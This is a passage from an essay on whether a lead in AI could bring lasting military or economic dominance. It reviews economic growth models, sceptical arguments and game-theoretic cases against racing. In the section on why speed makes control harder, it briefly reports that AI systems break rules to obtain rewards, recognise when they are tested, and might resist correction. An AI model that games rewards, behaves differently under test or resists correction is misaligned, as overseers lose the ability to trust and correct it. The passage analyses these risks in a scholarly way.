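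Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest if it had more than half of world output, accepted lower output for a while, and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The United States doesn't normally act like this, because its companies compete and many Americans would object to impoverishing other democracies. Davidson sees two ways such an effort could happen. The more likely one is that the United States and its allies extend controls like those on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The other is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

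### Resources in space

A second argument in the same Forethought article is about unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every economy on Earth, if it also had enough raw materials.

Claiming most of the solar system's energy would matter most for making a lead permanent. Otherwise, the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. If it had claimed 90% of the energy before then, they could copy all its technology and still have only a ninth as much energy. But a country with 60% of world output might get only about 60% of the energy unless the first to arrive could exclude the others, and Davidson leaves open whether that would be possible. The other countries would also see what was at stake and have years to object, since nobody can build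 power stations around the sun in secret.

### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson does not settle whether a lead would grow faster than rivals could copy it. Tobias Sytsma built a mathematical model of that contest for RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026, which shares its title with the newsletter post on efficiency gains cited earlier. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

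- Δx, the technology gap, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes its workers, whether human or AI.
- Δz, the deployment gap, is how much more AI labour the leader uses alongside its people.
- Δh, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 1.6 means five times and 4.6 means 100 times. The income gap, Δy, combines technology and deployment with Δκ, the gap in ordinary capital such as factories and machines:

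Δy = α × Δκ + (1 − α) × (Δx + Δz)

The constant α is the share of income that goes to capital, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. Three equations then give the yearly change in each gap:

change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × min(Δz, Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × max(Δz − Δh, 0)

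change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

The model uses the smaller of the two gaps, min(Δz, Δh), because a country learns only from AI that it can run. The term max(Δz − Δh, 0) is the hardware shortage, or zero if there is none.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | How the technology gap affects its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
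| λz | How the deployment gap affects its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How the hardware gap affects its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much running more AI improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income expands hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

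A negative λ makes a gap shrink. At −0.14, a gap halves in about five years if nothing else affects it, so a fourfold lead becomes a twofold lead. A positive λ makes a gap widen, and the larger the gap, the faster it widens. In the simulations, only λx can be positive. It combines the follower's copying, which narrows the gap, with the leader's use of its AI to build better AI, which widens it, and it is positive if the second effect is stronger.

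### Three routes to a lasting lead

Sytsma finds three ways for a temporary lead to grow. One is an intelligence explosion, in which λx is positive and the leader's better AI improves itself faster than the follower can copy it.

The deployment flywheel can widen the leader's advantage even if λx is negative. The leader uses its AI widely, learns from that use how to improve it, and then finds more uses for the improved AI. While there is enough hardware, the gap grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, meaning that learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than copying and saturated demand shrink the lead. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9, while λx and λz are both −0.2. The products are 0.81 and 0.04, so the gap widens quickly. It would still widen if β and ρ were only 0.3, because their product would be 0.09.

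The third route, hardware reinvestment, starts when hardware is scarce. The leader spends part of its higher income on data centres, which run more AI, which improves its technology and raises its income again. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, the gap grows when β × μ is greater than λx × (λh + μ). If β is 0.9 and λx and λh are both −0.2, the gap grows once μ exceeds about 0.036. Sytsma chose the range of μ to represent annual spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP on AI infrastructure, so this threshold corresponds to roughly 3.6% of GDP. Scarce chips slow the leader, but they can protect its lead if it can buy many more than the follower can.

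Slow investment in ordinary factories and machines delays the widening of the income gap but doesn't prevent it as long as AI hardware is plentiful, because the technology gap keeps growing in the meantime.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different values from the ranges above. Each run covered 20 years, and the leader started 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead. In about 21% of the runs, the follower was catching up. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining 28% also count as divergent, but the leader in those runs was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

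With quick investment in ordinary capital, lengthening the head start from 3 months to 24 raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, but hardly changed the share in which the follower caught up. A longer head start therefore mostly enlarged gaps that would have widened anyway.

Of the 2,024 runs in which the gap reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx, meaning that technology was self-reinforcing. Hardware reinvestment produced the gap in 80 of the other runs, and the flywheel did so in only two. The flywheel's condition is easy to meet, but AI use usually grows until hardware runs short, and hardware reinvestment then takes over. The gap took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold in runs with self-reinforcing technology, and longer in the others.

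Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. One option, "full-stack denial", combines restrictions on the leader's advanced chips with measures that slow its research and construction of data centres. Another is "ecosystem containment", in which the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

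| Follower's policy | 100-fold gap averted, self-reinforcing technology | 100-fold gap averted, other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped the follower, which averted the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing technology if it began strong denial while the gap was still small. Sytsma concludes that a follower that waits for proof that the gap is becoming permanent can lose its chance to prevent it.

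### How much the results depend on the assumptions

Half of the runs end in a 100-fold gap, but that share depends on how often the simulations assume self-reinforcing technology, so it is not the probability of such a gap. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs, or 2,500, should have had a positive value, which makes technology self-reinforcing from the start. About 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If self-reinforcement had only a 10% chance and the other assumptions stayed the same, about 13% of runs would be expected to reach a 100-fold gap. Sytsma used wide ranges because nobody knows the true values, and presents the simulations as a way to find patterns rather than as a forecast.

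The upper limit of 0.50 is also hard to justify. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software currently improves as much in six months as it would from a doubling of computing power. *Decisive Economic Advantage* then assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the software progress matters for the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. This gives a speed of about 0.5 at which the leader's technology would pull away. But the model multiplies λx by the existing gap, so the two speeds are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger gaps, the model makes the leader pull away faster than the estimate implies, by a margin that keeps growing.

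With a λx of 0.25, the middle of the positive range, a 10% technology lead would grow to more than a million-fold in 20 years, even without help from deployment or hardware. Unsurprisingly, most runs with a positive λx passed 100-fold, but no real economy could sustain that rate of growth. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap grew, fewer leads would keep widening, and gaps that would otherwise grow endlessly would become very large but limited.

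The results for denial partly reflect the same choice. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which turns it negative in about 12% of the runs that start with a positive value, close to the 11.5% in which denial worked. Medium and weak denial turn it negative in 8% and 4%, and worked in 6.2% and 3.0%. The follower fails against an intelligence explosion mainly because Sytsma gave it only a small effect on λx, the number that matters most. If a policy could stop the leader's AI from improving itself, it would do much better.

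A different weakness of the 92.8% success rate is that it comes from only about 80 runs. The model also doesn't explain how a country with a fifth of the leader's income would cut off the leader's chips. Today the leader, the United States, is the country restricting chips. China could restrict minerals, but the leader in the model can't find other suppliers or retaliate.

Like Davidson's argument, Sytsma's model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. Each AI agent is worth between 1 and 16 workers. At the upper figure, an agent works about four times as many hours as a person and is four times as efficient. In an appendix, Sytsma shows that a lasting lead is still possible if AI is an imperfect substitute for people, but mainly considers cases in which enough AI could still do most of the work. If some essential work needed people, extra agents would add less and less, and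 a ceiling like the tenfold one in the earlier example would rule out a 100-fold gap from automation alone.

The model also leaves out most political responses. Neither side can form alliances, go to war, steal technology on purpose or agree to slow down. The model also assumes that the leader's AI never escapes control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a simple game between the United States and China in which cooperation gives the highest growth, but each side has reason to sabotage the other, so both do. A follower that expected to fall permanently behind would have an especially strong motive for sabotage, which could keep the gap from reaching fivefold.

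Even a 100-fold income gap would not necessarily bring political control. The American economy is already roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. Sytsma does not claim that the follower would have to obey the leader. The follower could even be getting richer, but much more slowly than the leader.

### The White House paper on a second "Great Divergence"

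Some of these ideas have reached the White House. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the President's Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could make some countries pull away from the rest of the world, as industrialisation did. The Council mainly considers AI that can do some human tasks but not all, rather than AGI. It also promotes the Trump administration's policies at length, so it is not neutral about who is winning.

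The forecasts they collected for this kind of AI vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected it to raise American output by 0.9% to 1.6% over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expected a 7% rise worldwide. The highest estimate was 45% for the United States, which is only about 3.8% a year over ten years. If the United States gained the full 45% and China gained nothing, American output would rise 45% relative to China's. That would matter a great deal in a long competition, but it is far smaller than the gaps Davidson and Sytsma describe.

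The council's economists treat AI that could do every human task as a separate case, citing a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that output would grow by 45% every year. If one country grew at that rate and another at 3%, the ratio of their outputs would rise about 30-fold in ten years. The gap is again large because only one country would have fully automated.

Comparisons between countries give mixed evidence of a coming divergence. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although China's public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025. The council puts the American share of AI computing power at 74%, close to the 72% in the customs data. But a Microsoft estimate that the council quotes put Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, only 11 months behind the United States.

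AI use has spread much further than AI production. Only 19% of visits to ChatGPT came from the United States, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because many people there lack electricity. For now, the clearest gap in AI use is between the poorest countries and everyone else.

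## The case that a lead in AI does not become dominance

The arguments for military and economic dominance both assume that a state can quickly turn better AI into victory in war or a much larger economy. Sceptics can doubt this even if they accept that AI will become very powerful. Better technology has often given states less than they hoped, because enemies adapted, businesses took decades to use it well, or defeated people went on resisting.

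### Why being smarter and faster may not win wars

Alex Weisiger, who teaches political science at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the military argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published by the university's Perry World House. An AGI could make better decisions than human commanders and would certainly make faster ones, but Weisiger thinks neither advantage would make a great power easy to defeat. Weisiger takes no position on how soon AGI might arrive.

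Better decisions help less against an unpredictable opponent. Suppose an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has enough reserves to cover only one. If the defender chooses by coin toss, which game theorists call a mixed strategy, even a perfectly intelligent attacker will meet the reserves half the time. Better reasoning can't improve the attacker's odds, though finding out where the reserves went can.

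Weisiger's main example is Germany's conquest of France in 1940. The German army drew Allied forces into the Low Countries and attacked through the Ardennes forest. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. An AGI might have identified this plan as the best gamble available, but its success would still have depended on the Allies recognising it too late.

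Heavy firepower also makes it dangerous to mass troops in one place, so modern defenders spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI could find the way through such a defence that minimises the attacker's losses, but those losses might still be heavy. Defenders can use AI too, and Weisiger expects well-supplied defensive positions to become even harder to take.

Speed could help more, for example by letting drone swarms overwhelm local defences. But in Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and even netting. An enemy will concentrate on destroying whatever gives the other side an advantage, so an army that relies on AI-run weapons has to keep replacing them, and is limited by how many its factories can make. This is a problem for the United States, which has most of the AI chips, because China makes most of the world's small drones.

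Weisiger also points out that armed forces can get many of the benefits of speed from AI that is much less capable than AGI. A rival with good military AI would therefore be less vulnerable than an army like Iraq's in 2003.

This is a strong argument against expecting much from a lead of a few months. It is weaker against the view of Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of new weapons, and robot factories to build them. An attacker strong enough to strike in the north and the south at once doesn't need to guess where the reserves are. Russian and Ukrainian engineers can also answer each other's inventions quickly because they work at a similar technical level, but an army facing weapons 20 years ahead of its own might not know what to jam.

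Weisiger thinks hacking is where AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin, but notes that even Russia has not disabled Ukrainian society with cyberattacks. That record is less reassuring now that OpenAI's models can break into the UK AI Security Institute's hardened test network. Weisiger's stronger point is that an AGI has no reliable way into a computer physically disconnected from other networks. The Stuxnet worm did get into Iran's isolated enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on a USB stick, and destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran's nuclear programme recovered.

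### Ding's theory: spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

*Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines how past industrial revolutions changed the ranking of states. Ding argues that a state gains most by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, through its whole economy, which takes decades and a great many ordinary engineers. These technologies have uses in most industries, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Ding considers them more important to a state's rise than dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits, which is a common explanation.

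One of Ding's cases is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany had the most impressive new science-based industry, making almost nine tenths of the world's synthetic dyes by 1913. But the United States' share of world manufacturing grew far more. According to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, it rose from about 15% in 1880 to 32% in 1913, while Germany's rose from 9% to 15% and Britain's fell from 23% to 14%.

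Ding attributes much of the American rise to machine tools. British engineers had invented many of the basic ones, but American factories used them more widely to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. The machine-tool industry itself was small, but methods could spread easily from one industry to the next because American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and professional societies standardised screws and other parts.

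The United States also had abundant land and raw materials, and its population nearly doubled between 1880 and 1913, so machine tools can't explain all of its rise. The case still shows that a country leading a glamorous new industry can lose ground to one that makes better use of less glamorous industries.

If AI follows this pattern, the first country to build a superintelligence may not gain the most from it. Ding thinks the United States is currently better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy, because China concentrates more on a few leading sectors. But this kind of advantage grows slowly enough for rivals to respond. Even in 1913, when it made a third of the world's manufactured goods, the United States could not dictate to Britain or Germany.

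Superintelligence could break the pattern by removing the shortage of engineers that Ding's theory depends on. A factory owner could ask an AI to redesign the production line instead of waiting for colleges to train people who can. Governments might also remove other obstacles. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* notes that in the *AI 2027* scenario, states create special economic zones where companies can bypass the usual barriers to adoption. Even if a zone waives permits, someone still has to build the factories, connect them to power and find customers.

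### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy even if the models improve quickly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

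In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan notes that factory owners gained little from electricity when they merely replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. The big gains came around 40 years after the first power stations opened, once owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building. AI use may look similarly shallow at first. Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

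The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won the electricity "race": Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power stayed the same, and every developed country now has electricity. This is a good argument against obsessing over who is first, but it probably understates how much technology can shift the balance of power, because Ding's cases show that some states gained a lot by adopting new technologies faster than others.

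*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't show that AI will keep developing like earlier technologies. The obvious difference is that AI can do research on AI. Machine tools helped make better machine tools, but people had to design the new ones. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic's models recently improved about twice as fast as before, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is wary of this estimate because Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence shortly before selling shares to the public.

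Even if METR is right, a doubling is not yet a runaway acceleration. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had argued in September that AI's contribution to its own improvement was not producing one. In response to Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argues that delegating tasks to AI is several steps short of automating the whole research process, and that even automating the process need not speed up progress. People would still do the work between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. Narayanan accepts that this could stop being true in a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people.

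### Code, releases and productivity in 2026

Software is the best early test, because programmers adopted AI quickly and face few legal barriers. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Their explanation is that AI has made building software much faster but has helped far less with deciding what to build and with checking and delivering the result.

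A simple calculation supports this. If AI cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, a 30% gain in output would mean that coding had been about 23% of the work (1 − 1/1.3). Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time on coding, so a 30% gain is about what one would expect. At the top of that range, instant coding would raise output by a factor of 2.6.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect better models to remove the limit, because companies want people to remain accountable for what they ship. That seems right for a bank, but a government that thought it was losing a race might accept unchecked code in its drones. Accountability could therefore slow military AI much less than commercial AI.

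Effects on the whole economy are also small so far. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's economic model in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) to estimate that data-centre construction had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that accompanied it. Most of the equipment comes from abroad, so buying it adds little to American output. The estimate gives sceptics only limited support, because it measures the effect of spending on data centres and leaves out anything people produce with the AI that runs in them. Furman also sees some signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

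*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjustments for the business cycle. RAND points out that official statistics may miss some of AI's benefits, including much of the value of free chatbots. A free chatbot may make people better off, but it does little to help a state build ships or missiles.

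Future productivity growth matters more for the balance of power. Furman told Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, in July that he expected American productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. If a rival's productivity grew at 1.5% a year, 20 years of growth at 2.5% would raise American productivity by about 22% relative to the rival's. Growth at 10% would raise it about fivefold.

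Carollo and colleagues also expect large and lasting effects eventually. Slow growth now is weak evidence against the case for economic dominance, because an economy on the path Davidson describes would also look ordinary at first.

### The forecasts that 2026 overturned

Sceptics of AI have also been wrong about important things. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that 20 years ago even conservative computer scientists would have seen reason to panic if AI solved a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous maths problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI has since solved one, and Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, reports AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and problems of similar stature. AI also became much better at hacking within the year.

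These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who never claimed that models would stay weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned against adopting their view merely out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5. Mathematics is also unusually free of the obstacles they describe, since a computer can check a proof and nobody has to retrain staff or build a factory to use it. But the results count against the idea that invention itself must be slow. Weapons research probably faces more of these obstacles than mathematics but fewer than retail banking. It needs slow physical tests, but its customer is a single government that can order its forces to adopt the result.

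### Why superior force often fails to bring control

Even if the leader overcomes all this and wins its wars easily, it still has to get what it wanted from the people it defeated. Weisiger argues that the United States failed in Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. AI-written propaganda might not help, because even a perfectly worded message cannot persuade people to act against their core interests, and people who suspect that a message came from a foreign AI could resist more strongly.

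Most wars are also limited, meaning that a state uses only a fraction of its strength. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no military equal, but it left Somalia after losing 18 soldiers in one battle. It also failed to stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. Mateusz adds the extreme case of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off outsiders. India could quickly overrun the island if it accepted the deaths this would cause, so the losses a state will accept can matter more than its weapons.

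Robots could make occupation easier. The US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual treats 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 residents as a minimum. For Afghanistan's roughly 30 million people, that would have been 600,000, while foreign forces peaked at about 140,000. The Afghan army and police had to make up the difference, and they collapsed in 2021. A state with cheap robot soldiers could send the full number and keep them there for decades without any of its citizens dying. Robots would not make an occupation popular, but an occupier that wants only obedience might not care. Past failed occupations are therefore better evidence of what a democracy could achieve with AI than of what a ruthless dictatorship could.

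### How other states might balance against a leader

States that fear a much stronger state often build up their own forces or ally against it. Political scientists call this balancing. European powers formed one coalition after another against Napoleon until they defeated him. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima. China broke with the Soviet Union, its main communist ally, in the 1960s and later moved closer to the United States.

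Even friendly countries could balance against the state that leads in AI. The United States relies on Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese chipmaking and South Korean memory. If those governments came to fear American domination more than Chinese power, they could slow the growth of American computing power without using force. The brief cut-off of Claude Fable 5 gave them a small reason to worry. Amodei's proposal that democracies share the benefits of AI with countries that support them can be read as an attempt to prevent this reaction.

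States don't always balance against the strongest power. No great-power coalition formed against the United States after 1991, perhaps because it was too far ahead or because most major powers did not feel threatened. Coalitions also take time to organise. If a lead became decisive within a year, governments might lose the chance to respond while they were still arguing about whether it was real. A lead that took ten years and thousands of visible data centres to build would give them plenty of warning.

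### What would favour each side

Software releases and downloads are the figures to watch. If several more generations of models multiply the amount of code again but releases rise only slightly, Narayanan and Kapoor's account will look much stronger. If finished products increase as fast as code, AI has probably begun to take over deciding and checking too. Productivity growth well above Furman's 2.5%, especially in manufacturing and construction, would be stronger evidence for the dominance case than any number of mathematical proofs.

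AI research offers a more direct test. Narayanan predicts that progress will not jump suddenly even if individual tasks are completely automated. The prediction would be supported if a laboratory automated its research tasks and its progress was still held up by work its staff had to do. If a laboratory removed people from the process and its progress kept accelerating, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

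In war, the useful measure is how long a new weapon stays ahead of countermeasures. Weisiger's argument holds if capable opponents keep finding countermeasures within months. It would be in doubt if an army with better AI repeatedly broke through well-prepared defences with few losses, and opponents with modern weapons and enough supplies could not work out how to stop it.

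## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Some opponents of racing accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence could defeat anyone, and think this is the best reason not to race for it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) direct this argument at Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Commission advised Congress in 2024 to fund a project modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

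### The Manhattan trap, premise by premise

1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden jump in military power, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and a way to overcome nuclear deterrents.
2. States know this and care most about their own survival.
3. A rival therefore sees the project as a threat to its existence and may go to war to stop it.
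4. An AI that can defeat every army is just as dangerous to its makers if they lose control of it, and very fast progress makes that more likely.
5. Even if the makers keep control, the few people in charge of the AI gain the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

The case for racing to build superintelligence depends on the first two premises. Katzke and Futerman argue that the other three follow from those two, and that every state would therefore be safer if no state built superintelligence.

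They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is no race. The leader might keep its project secret, which is hard because it needs enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety. Spying makes matters worse. If the rival can steal the leader's research, the leader's work speeds up both programmes, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

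Critics of the trap reject different premises. Weisiger, Ding, and Narayanan and Kapoor all doubt the first. If they are right, the trap disappears, but so does the main reason to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, share many of Katzke and Futerman's worries but have doubts about the second premise. They expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. They also cite analysts who reject the third premise because they can't imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Aschenbrenner accepts the first two premises but thinks a large enough lead would leave time to keep the AI under control. Amodei responds to the fifth by arguing that democracies should limit how they use AI themselves.

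The step from the first premise to the fourth is only partly sound. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every rival would be a disaster, but losing control is likely only if the AI improves very quickly. A state might instead pull ahead slowly, as in Davidson's and Sytsma's economic arguments, and have years to test its systems. Katzke and Futerman consider this path less likely to bring dominance, since rivals would notice the state's progress and could copy the technology or interfere.

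### Why speed makes control harder

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train a model partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they may reward the wrong thing, such as passing a test instead of writing a program that works. The model may also learn a goal that produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already break rules to obtain rewards. Leading models can often tell when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no risk of a shutdown, so a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals might resist correction.

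Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how racing leaves less time to solve this problem. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. A developer could compensate by using more of its computing power for safety. If it would otherwise use 10% for 12 months, it could do the same work in six months with 20%. But its competitors could use that extra 10% of their own computing power to get ahead.

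Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and that AI can increasingly do the research itself, so slowing down would also delay safety work. This is a reasonable point, but much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that learning this has little value unless the developer is able to stop. A laboratory gains very little from discovering that its new model deceives its testers if it releases the model anyway because a rival is a month behind.

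Alignment would also remove only one of the five dangers they list. The others are deliberate misuse, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI. Governments would have to deal with these largely through laws, treaties and new institutions. AI might help draft a treaty in minutes, but legislators and rival governments would still need time to agree to it.

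Rendall and colleagues add a simpler danger, that a state that races may lose. At most one state can win, and the winner may be whichever takes the least care. China's shortage of chips makes it an unlikely winner today. But if an American crash programme persuaded Beijing to pool its chips in a programme of its own, and Chinese spies could steal American models, the United States might create the competitor it feared.

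### Power inside the winning state

American supporters of racing usually say that they want to protect democracy from Chinese domination. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American victory could end democracy in the United States. A company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment would control the AI. Whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the public as the United States had over its rivals.

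Someone who wants to seize power normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate. Nuclear weapons can't do these people's work, such as arresting judges or collecting taxes, and American presidents have controlled the weapons for 80 years without becoming dictators. A superintelligence could do that work, and it would refuse an illegal order only if its designers had built it to. Racing makes this safeguard less likely, because developers work in secret and the public has little time to debate what the AI should refuse.

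A slow project or a single international one would also put great power in a few hands, although either would leave more time to design checks. This danger is a weak reason for governments to hold back. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival, and a state can survive the loss of its democracy. American voters have more reason to worry about concentrated power than Xi Jinping does, since a president or party leader who expects to control the AI might even welcome it.

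### Whether states would race anyway

Two states can both prefer that nobody races and still end up racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

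If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even imperfect inspections could support a treaty. But the result depends on the payoffs, and here winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view would value winning alone much more highly.

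Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the racers' payoffs and change them in three steps. The table shows what one state gets in each case.

| | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

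Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the numbers matters. In the first three rows, racing is at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. Even in the third row, a state loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and gains if its rival races. So the dangers of racing and the doubts about dominance don't by themselves make restraint the better choice. Restraint is the better choice in the final row, which assumes that states can cooperate on safety, or deter one another from racing, well enough to make mutual restraint worth more than an uncontested lead.

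Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational United States would build a superintelligence. The United States believes there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese domination. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will choose the 10% risk. If a treaty with inspections cut the chance that China would build one to 5%, holding back would be safer.

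The example also assumes that foreign domination would be as bad as human extinction. If Washington considered domination only half as bad, and was sure that China could control its AI, the two risks would be equal even without a treaty.

Inspections may be harder than Katzke and Futerman expect. They argue that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI because the project would need the largest data centres. But the companies closest to superintelligence sell general-purpose models, and OpenAI uses about half its computing power to serve customers. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing as well as where they were. Katzke and Futerman concede that their plan would be harder to enforce if developers could train across many sites or with far fewer chips.

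### The "suicide region"

A more pessimistic model suggests that even a terrible shared danger would not stop the race. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, imagines two states that are each deciding whether to launch an AGI. The model uses five quantities:

- V is the value of the prize.
- I is the cost of building the AGI.
- π is the chance that the AGI stays under control, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
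- D is the loss to each state if it doesn't.
- S is the loser's share of the prize.

The state that launches is the leader and the other is the follower:

leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

A state launches once leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when Tan sets them equal. The smallest prize that makes a state launch is then:

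V* = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

If the winner takes everything, S is zero and the threshold is I / π. The size of the catastrophe does not affect the threshold, because a state that waits suffers it too.

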